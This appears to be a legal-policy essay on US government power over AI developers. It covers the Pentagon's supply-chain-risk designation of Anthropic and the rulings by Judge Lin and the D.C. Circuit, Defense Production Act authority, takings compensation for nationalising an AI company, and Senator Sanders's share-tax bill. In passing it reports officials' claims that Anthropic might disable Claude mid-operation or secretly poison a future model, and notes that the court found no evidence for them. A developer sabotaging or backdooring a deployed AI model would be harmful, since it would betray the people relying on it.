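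Hegseth followed with formal determinations under two statutes on 3 March. The first, 10 U.S.C. 3252, dates from a 2010 law that lets the Pentagon exclude risky suppliers from its national security systems. The second, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The only analysis behind the designation under the 2010 law was a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the official who was negotiating with Anthropic. He called the company hostile and warned that it might disable Claude during a military operation. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

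Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because, as Lawfare explained, challenges under the 2018 law must go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. The rest of the case went to Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco, who issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March suspending Trump's order, Hegseth's post and the designation under the older law. The injunction did not require the Pentagon to keep buying Claude.

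### What the California judge decided

Lin gave final judgment on 27 August without a trial because the main facts were undisputed. She ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. Hegseth's post had accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael's memorandum counted its dealings with the press as part of the risk. The government argued that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused in private. Lin rejected this because Anthropic had kept similar limits for two years while the Pentagon praised its work, and officials raised a supply chain risk only after the disagreement became public.

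She also held that the government had denied Anthropic due process by punishing it without notice or a chance to respond. With that chance, Anthropic could easily have corrected Michael's main error. Undisputed evidence showed that a deployed model does not change by itself, that Anthropic cannot access military systems to alter it, and that the Pentagon tests each new model before using it. By the end of the case, the government had dropped the claim about a shutdown during an operation and argued only that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future model.

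Lin ruled that the designation also broke the 2010 law. That law defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, which she read as covering covert attacks, not open disagreement about a contract. Hegseth had skipped safeguards that Congress required, such as telling its committees which milder measures he had considered. The government conceded that no statute supported the ban on contractors' other dealings with Anthropic.

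The threat to use the Defense Production Act hurt the government's case. Lin observed that applying the Act to Anthropic would have meant the company was essential to national security, which was hard to reconcile with calling it a security threat a few days later. If officials take both positions on another company, its lawyers will probably use the contradiction in court.

Anthropic lost one of its main claims. Relying on the steel seizure case, it argued that Trump's order to every agency to stop using its products violated the separation of powers because neither a statute nor the Constitution authorised it. Lin replied that a claim that a president has exceeded a statute is not by itself a constitutional claim. She found that Anthropic's brief references to procurement laws and to Congress's control of spending did not show that Trump had clearly exceeded his constitutional authority.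 She also ruled for several agencies that had taken no final action against Anthropic. Her judgment therefore leaves open whether a president can tell agencies not to buy from a company for reasons other than punishing its speech.

Lin's ruling also leaves most of Rozenshtein's questions unanswered. She protected what Amodei and the company said about Claude's limits, but did not decide whether training a model is itself expression. If a president sent Anthropic a short order under Title I without insulting the company on social media, Anthropic would have much less evidence of retaliation.

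Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, gave the opposing view for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials. Thayer accepted that invoking national security should not end judicial review, but argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product. That uncertainty is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from another supplier, which Lin agreed it could do, but it does not explain why the housing finance regulator also had to stop using Claude.

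### The appeal court in Washington disagreed

The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the Pentagon from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law while it considered the case. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the military obtains AI during an active conflict, as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. But it agreed to hear the case quickly, and held the argument on 19 May.

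On 25 September the court ruled against Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems posed a risk covered by the law. The majority concluded that weighing the risks of a new technology was Hegseth's job, and that he had not exceeded his authority under the 2018 law or the Constitution. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

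The two courts disagreed partly because they applied different definitions. The 2018 law refers to the risk that "any person" may sabotage or manipulate a product, while the older law says "an adversary", so under the 2018 law the Pentagon did not have to show that Anthropic was an enemy. The 2018 law also lets an agency act before hearing from the supplier in urgent national security cases. The courts also differed over how far to trust the Pentagon's judgment. Lin looked for evidence that Anthropic might sabotage its model and found none, while the majority in Washington was more willing to let the Pentagon judge that risk.

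On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, which Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) summarises, Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, similarly warned in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors no longer know what might count as a risk. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to take the case because it has reversed pro-government rulings by its own panels in three major cases since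 2018. The petition was still pending when Morse wrote on 20 November.

The government appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, but both sides asked that court to wait for the D.C. Circuit, and it has not yet ruled. Under the current rulings, the Pentagon can use the 2018 law to exclude Claude from its own systems, but it cannot enforce Hegseth's ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic. Lin's judgment also protects the company's sales to the civilian agencies that cut it off.

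### Whether the Act is still in force

Most of the Defense Production Act expires unless Congress renews it, and since 2025 Congress has done so only for short periods. Those provisions lapsed on 30 September 2025, when the government shut down, and a stopgap funding law restored them in November until 30 January 2026 (Holland & Knight, 2025). An annual defence law then extended them to 30 September 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2026).

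Congress extended the Act before it was due to lapse that September. The stopgap text published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) moved the expiry date to 11 December 2026 and changed nothing else in the Act. The measure passed the Senate by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, and became law on 2 September, as GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reported. A separate House bill to modernise and renew the Act, introduced the day after Hegseth's ultimatum, had won committee approval. The stopgap included none of that bill's changes, so Title I stayed as it was when Hegseth threatened to use it.

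If Congress let the Act lapse, a president could no longer issue new Title I orders. A few provisions are permanent, including the government's power to review foreign investments and the protection for companies that obeyed earlier orders. The president could still issue compulsory orders under the Selective Service Act, but only for "articles or materials". The Defense Production Act also covers services, which makes it much easier to apply to a company that sells access to a model running on somebody else's computers.

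## If Congress nationalised an AI company, what would it have to pay?

Congress could make the government the owner of an AI company by passing a new Act, as long as the government paid. The statutes that let a president direct a company or occupy its plant do not transfer ownership. In *Kohl v. United States* (1876), a dispute over land for a post office in Cincinnati, the Supreme Court confirmed that the federal government can take private property by compulsion for purposes within its powers. Congress's powers over interstate trade and national defence would easily cover an AI company. In the steel seizure case, Justice William Douglas argued that presidents could not seize property alone, partly because the government must pay for it and only the branch able to raise the money can authorise a seizure.

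Of the Takings Clause's two conditions, "public use" is easy to meet, but just compensation could cost more than a trillion dollars.

### Public use

In the 1960s, 72 private landowners owned 47% of Hawaii's land, and many families owned their houses but could only rent the land under them. The state passed a law that let these families ask it to buy the land compulsorily and sell it to them. In *Hawaii Housing Authority v. Midkiff* (1984), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law. It ruled that breaking up such concentrated ownership was a legitimate public purpose, even though the land went from one private owner to another. The Court went further in *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005), when it voted five to four to let a Connecticut city take Susette Kelo's house for a private development that was supposed to bring jobs but was never built.

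Preventing accidents with dangerous AI models, or securing the models for the armed forces, is at least as strong a purpose as either of these. *Kelo* is unpopular and the Court may narrow it, but Justice Sandra Day O'Connor's dissent accepted that governments may take property into public ownership, as they do for roads and military bases. An ordinary nationalisation would therefore probably satisfy the dissenters too. An Act that took OpenAI to hand it to a rival would be easier to attack, because the *Kelo* majority said a government may not take property merely to benefit a particular private party.

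### A grant from the state is still property

In 1795 Vermont gave a company the exclusive right to run a toll bridge near Brattleboro for 100 years. Local officials later used a state law to turn the bridge into a free public road, and awarded the company $4,000. Daniel Webster, who had won the Dartmouth College case, represented the company and again argued that the state was breaking the contract in a charter. In *West River Bridge v. Dix* (1848), the Supreme Court ruled that a franchise, a special right granted by the state, is "property, and nothing more", and that a state can take it like any other property if it pays.

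In 1888 Congress authorised the government to take a lock and dam from a Pennsylvania company that charged boats to use them, but told the court valuing the property to ignore the company's franchise, its right to charge tolls. In *Monongahela Navigation v. United States* (1893), the Supreme Court held that the government had to pay for the franchise too, and that courts, not Congress, decide what compensation is just. Congress therefore cannot set the price of an AI company by law, although the British Parliament can. The decision also weakens the argument that a company's charter entitles the government to a discount, because if the government must pay for a toll monopoly that a state granted, it must surely pay for a business whose charter gives it no monopoly.

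The main exception concerns permissions that the government can withdraw. In *United States v. Fuller* (1973), a rancher in Arizona had permits to graze cattle on federal land next to his own, which made his own land more valuable. The Court ruled by five votes to four that the government did not have to pay for that extra value when it took the ranch. *A New, New Takings Analysis Blooms in New York* gives the reason: the government need not pay for value it has created. If Congress licensed only a few companies to build the most advanced models, each licence would be valuable because it was scarce. If officials could revoke the licence, the government might not have to pay for that value when it took the company. *Fuller* gives much less support to the broader argument that AI companies owe their value to publicly funded research or to text that the public wrote, because neither depended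 on a permission that the government could take back.

### Paying for a business as well as its property

In November 1942 the Army took over the Kimball Laundry in Omaha to wash soldiers' clothes. It kept most of the 180 employees and returned the plant in March 1946. The laundry had nowhere else to work, so it stopped serving its customers. A jury awarded it rent of $70,000 a year and about $46,000 for damage to the plant, but the trial judge would not let the jurors consider the customers it had lost. In *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that the government also had to pay for the temporary use of the laundry's customer relationships, if the laundry could prove they had value.

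The Court said that a government that takes only a building normally owes nothing for the business inside, because the owner can move the business elsewhere. If the government takes the business in order to run it, it must also pay for any going-concern value, the amount by which an established business is worth more than its physical property. The Court applied Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes's test, "what has the owner lost, not what has the taker gained". The price of an AI company would therefore not depend on how much its technology was worth to the Pentagon.

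Compensation covers only value that could pass to a buyer, so a founder's personal hopes for the company don't count. The owner also needs solid evidence for any intangible value. But the Court said that even a business losing money can have going-concern value, and that its gross income may be a relevant measure. This would help the shareholders of an AI developer that spends more than it earns.

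Staff are harder to value. The Court reasoned that a new owner can buy the momentum that good management gives a business, but that this momentum fades unless the new owner adds its own skill and effort. A private buyer of Anthropic would expect most of its researchers to stay and would pay accordingly. Compensation is an estimate of what such a buyer would pay, so the government would probably have to pay for a team that might resign after the takeover.

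A temporary takeover can also be expensive. In May 1943 the government took possession of coal mines across the country to end a strike, and the Pewee Coal Company lost about $2,200 because the government had ordered higher pay for workers. In *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951), the Supreme Court made the government cover that loss, again by five votes to four. Four of the five justices in the majority reasoned that whoever runs a business gets its profits and must bear its losses. If officials ran Anthropic for a year and stopped most of its sales for safety reasons, the company would still owe payments on its computing contracts, and the government would probably have to cover much of the resulting loss.

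### Model weights, secrets and patents

If the government took every copy of a model's weights, it would have to pay the company their full value. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a case about officials who demanded part of some farmers' raisin crop, the Supreme Court held that the duty to pay applies to movable goods as well as land. If the government only copied the weights, the company could still sell access to the model. No court has yet had to price a copied model, but one might award something like a licence fee, as courts award rent for the temporary use of a building. If officials then published the copy or let it leak, the company would lose most of the weights' value.

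*Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, the 1984 case that recognised trade secrets as property, suggests that much would depend on what the government had promised. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency test data on its pesticides. From 1972 to 1978 the law let companies mark such data as secret, and the Court held that disclosing data submitted in those years could be a taking. A 1978 law then set out how the agency could use and disclose companies' data, and the Court held that Monsanto had no claim over data it submitted afterwards because it had accepted these terms in exchange for permission to sell pesticides.

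A developer that gives officials early access to a model under a promise of secrecy would therefore have a good claim if they broke the promise. The outcome is less clear if a future law made handing over the weights a condition of releasing a model. The government would cite *Monsanto*, and the company would cite *Horne*, in which the Court said that the right to sell ordinary produce is not a special benefit that the government can make conditional on giving up property, and contrasted raisins with dangerous pesticides. A judge would have to decide whether a frontier model is more like raisins or a dangerous pesticide, and the developers' own warnings about their models would help the government.

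Musk's xAI has used the secrecy argument against a much milder rule, California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. According to Lawfare, xAI claims that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation. The Institute for Law & AI notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have already published summaries under the law. That makes it harder to believe that the required disclosure destroys the value of a company's secrets, but it would not weaken a claim over model weights, which neither company publishes for its leading models.

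Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* points out that frontier models cost a great deal to train and lose their value within months as newer models appear. Most of a leading developer's market value must therefore come from models it has not yet built. A government that took only the current weights should pay far less than one that bought the company, but its copy would soon be out of date.

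A separate federal statute, 28 U.S.C. 1498, lets the government and its contractors use any patented invention without permission. The owner cannot get a court order to stop them, and can only sue for "reasonable and entire compensation", usually a royalty. The same statute covers copyright. Dolbow notes that the Supreme Court has never squarely decided whether patents are private property under the Takings Clause, and that the Federal Circuit, the appeal court for patent cases, has consistently rejected claims that they were taken. This matters less because the statute gives owners a right to payment anyway. The statute does not cover trade secrets, so it would not apply to unpublished weights.

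### Could California do it?

States also have the power of eminent domain, and OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in California. In the closest precedent, the city of Oakland went to court to buy the Oakland Raiders football team compulsorily after the team announced in 1980 that it was moving to Los Angeles.

The city won the first round in *City of Oakland v. Oakland Raiders* (1982), when the California Supreme Court held that state law allowed a city to take intangible property, including the contracts and league membership that made up most of a football team. The court found no case of a city taking over a professional team, but noted that the city of Visalia owned a minor-league baseball team and that courts had long accepted public stadiums. It sent the case back for a trial on whether running the team would be a public use.

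The city eventually lost on different grounds. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate trade between the states, and courts have long inferred that a state may not burden that trade excessively. In *City of Oakland v. Oakland Raiders* (1985), the California Court of Appeal found that the football league was a national joint venture whose teams shared their income, so one city's power to keep a team in place forever would harm all the other teams. It called this "parochial meddling with the national economy". Oakland could have bid for the team like any other buyer without raising this problem, but it could not use its powers as a government to take it.

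A footnote left open whether a state could stop an ordinary business that was not part of such a venture from leaving. AI companies do not depend on each other as football teams do, which would help California. But AI companies have customers all over the country, and a California takeover of Anthropic would affect them far more than Oakland's plan would have affected football fans in Ohio.

California would also be limited to property within its borders. Delaware's corporation law treats shares in a Delaware company as located in Delaware, so California might be able to take only offices, computers and files. Baltimore lost its football team, the Colts, while Maryland was preparing to take it by eminent domain. Axley's *Throwing the Challenge Flag* explains that the team's property had already left the state. An AI company could copy its weights to a data centre in Nevada much faster than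 a football team could move. Congress would not have this problem, because its power covers every state.

### What happened when Congress took the railways

The United States has not nationalised a profitable modern industry in peacetime, but in the 1970s it took over most of the railways of the Northeast. Eight large railways in the region had gone bankrupt, including the Penn Central, by far the largest. The Regional Rail Reorganization Act, which became law in January 1974, set up a government body to plan a smaller network and transfer the tracks and trains to a new company, Conrail. In exchange, the old railways would receive Conrail shares and up to $500 million in federally guaranteed bonds.

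The railways' creditors and owners sued, arguing that the shares might be worth far less than the property, and that the Act forced the Penn Central to keep running trains at a loss while the planners worked. In the *Regional Rail Reorganization Act Cases* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld the Act because an older law, the Tucker Act, lets people sue the United States for compensation. Congress had not withdrawn that right, so the owners could claim cash for whatever the shares and bonds did not cover. The same right would probably protect an AI company's shareholders if Congress set too low a price.

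The Court also rejected the owners' claim to full payment in cash, because it saw the Act as reorganising bankrupt companies and not as an exercise of eminent domain. Congress could not treat a healthy AI company this way, so it would probably have to pay the shareholders in cash or in something they could sell for the same amount.

Conrail took over the railways' property on 1 April 1976, before anybody had agreed what it was worth. Earlier that year, Congress had added a guarantee that the government would give each railway certificates for the net liquidation value of its property, with 8% annual interest. That value was roughly what the railway could have raised by closing down and selling everything, and a special court had to work it out. In *In re the Valuation Proceedings under Sections 303(c) & 306* (1977), the court's presiding judge, Henry Friendly, was still dealing with basic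 questions such as whether the government could pay in anything but cash.

The Office of Management and Budget's *Proposed Settlement of Penn Central Litigation* (1980), a confidential briefing for President Carter, records that the government first valued Penn Central's property at about $500 million, while the company demanded about $12 billion. The case was costing the government about $20 million a year, and its lawyers did not expect a final ruling until the mid-1980s. They thought the court was more likely than not to set a value above $1.5 billion, and advised settling for less.

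The two sides announced a settlement three days later at $1.46 billion, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *1980 Briefing for President Carter on the Proposed Penn Central Settlement*. Interest since 1976 raised the cost to about $2.1 billion. The government also got Penn Central's Conrail shares, which were then worthless. Officials expected critics to say that this nationalised Conrail, and prepared to answer that it had been "de facto, a nationalized company" since the Act.

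Thompson (1985), an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, put the cost of buying the bankrupt railways' property at about $3 billion, and the Treasury spent about $3 billion more on new track and equipment by 1980. Congress later found that the government had invested more than $7 billion in rail service in the region. Conrail began to make money in 1981, after it had cut tens of thousands of jobs and Congress had loosened railway regulation. The government sold it to the public in 1987 for $1.9 billion, in what Conrail calls the largest American share offering until then.

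The dispute was so wide because whole railways are sold too rarely to have a market price. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI unit would be similarly hard to value because they have no shares of their own. Anthropic would be much easier to value because its shares trade every day.

### Setting the price

Fair market value is the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. In *Kimball*, the Court admitted that when the sale is compulsory, this price is "a guess, as well informed as possible". The best evidence is frequent sales of similar property, so for a listed company it is the share price. OpenAI has not listed, so a court would have to rely on what investors paid in recent funding rounds and on expert estimates.

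News of a takeover would change the price, so courts ignore the effect of the taking. In *United States v. Miller* (1943), the Supreme Court held that if the government was likely to need land for a federal project from the start, the owners could not claim the increase in value that the project had brought. In *United States v. Virginia Electric* (1961), it applied the same idea in the owner's favour, saying that the government may not pay less because the threat of a taking has lowered the price. If a nationalisation bill halved Anthropic's share price, its shareholders should still receive what their shares were worth before the bill.

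Lawful regulation is different because a willing buyer would take it into account. In 1944 the War Department requisitioned about 760,000 pounds of black pepper from a trading company that wanted 22 cents a pound. The wartime price ceiling was under 7 cents. In *United States v. Commodities Trading Corp.* (1950), the Court held that the ceiling price was just compensation, although the government had set the ceiling.

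If the government paid about $1.4 trillion for Anthropic's shares, the valuation at which the company hoped to list, and the Treasury borrowed all of it at an assumed rate of 4.5%, the interest would be about $63 billion a year. The government would also get the company's cash, which was $131 billion before the listing. If it used all of that cash to repay debt, Anthropic would still have to earn about $57 billion a year to cover the interest, which is more than almost any company in the world earns.

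Suppose that Congress might pass a strict licensing law that would halve Anthropic's value, and that the $1.4 trillion figure assumes no such law.

| Situation when the government takes the company | Compensation | Interest per year at 4.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers expect no strict rules | $1.4 trillion | $63 billion |
| Buyers see an even chance of the licensing law | $1.05 trillion | about $47 billion |
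| The licensing law is in force | $700 billion | about $32 billion |
| No licensing law, but news of the takeover has halved the share price | $1.4 trillion | $63 billion |

The company's shares trade at the same price in the last two cases, but the owners receive twice as much in one of them. A court would therefore have to decide why the price had fallen. If Congress passed the licensing law in March and the takeover in September, the owners would argue that the law was the first step in the taking. The government would need to show that the law had a separate purpose, such as safety, and would have a better case if the law also applied to Google and OpenAI.

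Huddleston and DeHaven (2026), in *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety*, warn that regulators may hesitate to enforce rules that would lower the value of a company the government partly owns. Before a purchase, the government has an incentive to regulate strictly, because strict rules make the company cheaper. Share prices already reflect investors' guesses about future regulation, so a court that used Anthropic's market price should not deduct anything more for rules that investors expect.

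Porcaro's cheaper plan, to seize only the two shares that control Anthropic, depends on how a court would value control. The government would argue that a buyer would pay very little for shares with no claim on profits. Their owners would reply that buyers regularly pay extra for control of a company, and that under *Kimball* a court can consider what property is worth to its owner when it has no market price. Holders of ordinary Class A shares would also have a complaint, because the company's new controller might not care about profits. No court has settled whether they would be owed anything.

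If Congress took only part of a company, it would still have to pay for that part. Ilya Somin makes this point in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) about Senator Sanders's plan to take half of the largest AI companies' stock.

### Rules that only lower a company's value

The main test for when regulation counts as a taking also comes from a case involving the Penn Central railway, *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978). The railway wanted to build an office tower of more than 50 storeys above Grand Central Terminal, and the city refused because the station was a protected landmark. The Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that the city did not have to pay, partly because the railway could still run the station as it always had and earn a reasonable return. The Court considered how much the rule cost the owner, how far it upset the owner's reasonable investment expectations,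 and the character of the government's action. A physical invasion of property is more likely to be a taking than a general restriction on its use.

A law that required a licence before a company released a powerful model would probably pass this test. The company could still sell its existing models and any new ones officials approved. Its investors could hardly claim that regulation was unexpected, because the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a public statement in 2023 that compared the risk from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. A rule that applied to every developer would also look like ordinary safety regulation. The owners would have a better argument if the rule covered only one company, or if officials refused every application without giving reasons.

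Some licence conditions could fall under a stricter rule. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Court held that California had taken farmers' property by letting union organisers onto their land for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. It made an exception for reasonable health and safety inspections required as a condition of a permit, which should cover government inspectors at an AI laboratory. The Court based its exceptions partly on traditional limits on property rights. Merrill argues in *The Meaning of "Taken for Public Use"* that courts would do better to ask what those words in the Takings Clause imply about when the government must pay.

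A temporary pause on training new models resembles a building moratorium. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), planners stopped most building around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while they worked out how to protect the water. The Court refused to treat this as an automatic taking and applied the *Penn Central* test, though it said a moratorium of more than a year deserved special scepticism. An AI company could keep selling its current models during a pause, so it would lose less than a landowner who could not build at all. A long pause could still hurt it badly, since its existing models would age while it kept paying for computers.

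In 1942, the government ordered most gold mines to close to free miners and equipment for work more essential to the war. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958), the Court held that the government owed the owners nothing, because it had not taken possession of the mines or used them. The government had to pay Pewee because it had run the company's coal mine. Similarly, a government that ordered Anthropic to stop training new models would have a stronger case against paying than one that took over the laboratory and stopped the training itself.

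Whether the government must pay for permanently banning an entire line of business is harder to predict. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the Court held that a state must normally pay if a regulation removes all economic value from someone's land. It added that owners of other kinds of property should know that new rules might make it worthless, because states have traditionally controlled trade more closely than land. Model weights have this weaker protection, so even a total ban on a dangerous model might not require compensation.

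Congress can also force a change of owner without buying anything. A 2024 law made the Chinese company ByteDance choose between selling TikTok's American business and losing access to the American market. TikTok argued that this was an uncompensated taking. The D.C. Circuit rejected the claim in December 2024, finding that the law had not removed all the value of ByteDance's property because ByteDance could still sell. A law that required an AI company's foreign owners to sell their shares would have a good chance of surviving the same challenge, although sellers facing a deadline would probably get a poor price.

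## Could the government take shares as a tax?

A government has to pay for shares it takes under eminent domain, but not for what it collects in tax. Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (S. 4825), introduced on 18 June 2026, relies on this difference. It would make AI companies pay a one-time tax in their own stock, leaving the federal government with half of each company. A public fund would hold the shares. In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, his office estimated the fund's size from current share valuations.

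The idea came from two law professors, Bearer-Friend and Polcz (2025), who proposed in *Sharing the Algorithm* a tax on AI firms payable in shares, so that the public would get a voice in the companies as well as revenue. They did not have a controlling stake in mind. The 50% rate is Sanders's own figure, and Bearer-Friend told GW Today, in *Ask a GW Expert*, that they had never specified one.

### Which companies would owe the tax

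The tax applies to any corporation or partnership with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI businesses. The bill counts AI data centres, AI computing infrastructure, AI services and advanced robotics as AI businesses. "AI services" means developing, distributing or selling a model trained with at least 10^25 operations, a threshold that the Treasury would adjust each year.

The other three definitions cover many companies that develop no models. A data centre counts if it draws more than 20 megawatts and has liquid cooling or very high-power racks, even if nobody runs AI in it. "Computing infrastructure" includes chips, networking equipment and storage destined for AI data centres, so Nvidia would owe half its stock too. *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (Axios, 2026) lists the "massive" universe of AI companies among the bill's practical problems.

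The tax also applies in full as soon as a company crosses the threshold. A robotics company with receipts of $199 million would owe nothing, while one with $201 million would owe a 50% stake. Splitting the company in two would not avoid the tax, because the bill adds together the receipts of businesses under common control.

Companies with other lines of business would have to separate them from AI within 90 days of the bill becoming law. After that, the AI company could not run any other business, share directors with a company outside AI, or form joint ventures with one. Alphabet would have to separate Google DeepMind, and probably its AI data centres, from its search engine. By comparison, the 2024 law on TikTok gave ByteDance 270 days to sell a single business. The tax would be due at the deadline even if the separation was unfinished, and the bill does not specify whose shares the government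 would then receive.

Under one of the separation rules, an AI company may not be "held by" any entity engaged in another business. Read literally, this would force Amazon and Google to give up their shares in Anthropic, and Microsoft its stake in OpenAI. It might even bar pension funds from owning shares. The drafters may have meant only controlling owners, but the text is not limited to them.

### How the shares would change hands

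Each company would issue new shares and give them to the Treasury without payment. To give the Treasury a fraction r of the total, a company with S shares would have to issue S × r / (1 − r) new ones. At a rate of 50%, a company with 1 billion shares would issue another 1 billion. Existing shareholders would keep all their shares but would own 50% of the company instead of 100%.

A company that underpaid by any amount would owe enough shares to bring the Treasury's stake to 60%, which in this example means 1,500 million in total. A company that issued 999 million shares instead of 1,000 million would have to issue another 501 million, unless it could use the exception in existing tax law for mistakes made in good faith.

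| Situation | Private holders' shares | Treasury's shares | Treasury's stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tax | 1,000 million | 0 | 0% |
| After the tax | 1,000 million | 1,000 million | 50% |
| With the penalty | 1,000 million | 1,500 million | 60% |
| After the tax, the company gives staff 100 million new shares | 1,100 million | 1,100 million | 50% |
| After the tax, the company buys back 100 million shares from private holders | 900 million | 1,000 million | 52.6% |

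The fourth row results from a continuing levy, under which a company would have to give the Treasury one share for every share it issued after the initial tax. This would include shares that employees receive under awards made before the bill existed.

The levy would make it expensive to raise money by selling shares. Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion after paying the tax, with 2 billion shares at $500 each, and wants to raise $50 billion. Ordinarily it would sell 100 million shares. Under the levy, investors know that the Treasury will get a free share for every one they buy, so they will pay only about $475, and the company has to sell about 105 million. The original owners' shares fall in value from $500 billion to $475 billion, and the Treasury gains the $25 billion they lose. In effect, the Treasury gets half of any money that new investors put in. Companies would therefore borrow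 more, or build fewer data centres.

The last row of the table shows that a buyback would give the government a majority. At exactly 50% it could block any proposal that needed a majority, but might not be able to pass one. Usually 50% would be enough to win, because some private holders never vote. Delaware companies also elect directors by plurality unless their own rules say otherwise, so the candidates with the most votes win. Even if every other shareholder who voted backed a rival slate, the government's candidates would take every seat up for election as long as one private share went unvoted.

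### What would happen to Anthropic's special shares

The bill requires companies to hand over shares in proportion to those outstanding, "including by class of interest". This would stop founders from keeping control through special stock. If Meta's AI business became a separate company with Meta's present share classes, the government would receive as many high-vote shares as existing holders have. Mark Zuckerberg's voting power would fall from 61% to about 30%.

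Control of Anthropic rests on the trust's single Class T share, which elects a majority of the board, and the founders' single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the general vote. The bill defines equity as any stock in the corporation, so it covers both. It also overrides any charter limit on the number of shares. Anthropic would therefore have to issue a second share of each class to the Treasury.

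The trust and the government would then each hold one of the two votes that elect a majority of Anthropic's directors, and neither could elect anyone without the other. If they disagreed, the sitting directors would stay in office under Delaware law, and a judge could eventually appoint a custodian to break the deadlock. The founders would lose their majority. If the 50.1% belongs to the class as a whole, the two Class F shares would carry about 25% each. The Treasury's half of the Class A stock would add about another 25%, giving it half the general vote. The bill does not specify how to divide the powers of a class designed for one share, so a court would probably have to decide.

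At the penalty rate, Anthropic would have to issue the Treasury one and a half Class T shares, giving the government 60% of the class and the power to choose most of the board alone. This is close to Porcaro's plan for seizing only the two controlling shares, except that the government would pay nothing for its shares.

Like the trust's members, the people who voted the government's shares would have no financial interest in Anthropic, but politicians would choose them.

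### Who would vote the government's shares

An Independent Commission for Democratic AI, with seven members serving five-year terms, would vote the shares and manage the fund. The president would pick the members from lists, subject to Senate confirmation. The Senate majority leader would supply the lists for four seats, including those for labour, AI expertise and national security, and the Speaker of the House would supply the lists for the other three. No more than four members could come from one party. The president could remove a member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, but the Supreme Court has been cutting back such protections since 2020, so the commission might be less independent than its name suggests.

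The commission would put as many representatives on each company's board as its shares allowed. These directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. Shareholders can ordinarily sue directors who sacrifice the company's interests to an outside aim. The bill removes that risk by making the five goals a proper purpose even when they conflict with the other owners' financial interests, whatever state law or the company's charter requires. It also expressly overrides the duties of public benefit corporations.

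Sanders wants the public to be able to slow AI down, but one clause of his proposal would make this difficult. It forbids the commission to vote its shares in two competing AI companies in any way that has the effect of coordinating their competitive conduct. The clause is meant to stop a common owner from turning rivals into a cartel, but an agreed slowdown among rivals is also a kind of cartel. Voting to delay training at both Anthropic and OpenAI would therefore probably break the rule, and if the commission slowed only one of them, the other would pull ahead.

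The fund could pay out up to 5% of its value each year. On $7 trillion, that is $350 billion, or roughly $1,000 for each American, the payment Sanders has promised. The bill does not specify where the cash would come from. Few companies pay dividends anywhere near 5% of their market value, and young AI developers need their money for computers. The bill provides that no payout shall require the sale of shares, but it does not forbid sales. Bearer-Friend and Polcz suggest that the fund could borrow against its holdings, but this would leave taxpayers exposed if share prices fell.

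### Is it a tax or a taking?

The best argument for the bill is Congress's broad power to tax. A tax does not have to give the payer anything of equal value in return, and it can be high. The federal estate tax takes up to 40% of large fortunes.

Supporters can also cite *Flint v. Stone Tracy* (1911), which upheld a 1% federal tax on corporate income above $5,000. Congress had passed the tax in 1909 and described it as an excise on doing business as a corporation. An excise is a tax on an activity or privilege, not on owning something. The challengers argued that only the states could tax the corporate form, because only the states granted it. The Supreme Court held that Congress could tax the use of the form's advantages, such as limited liability, easily transferred shares and a business that outlives its owners.

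In practice, the federal government benefits from the idea that incorporation is a privilege mainly through *Flint*, which gives it a reason to tax companies, even those chartered by a state. But *Flint* concerned a small cash tax on income and does not establish that Congress can demand half the company. S. 4825 also applies to partnerships, so it depends on taxing AI activity and not on the privilege of incorporation.

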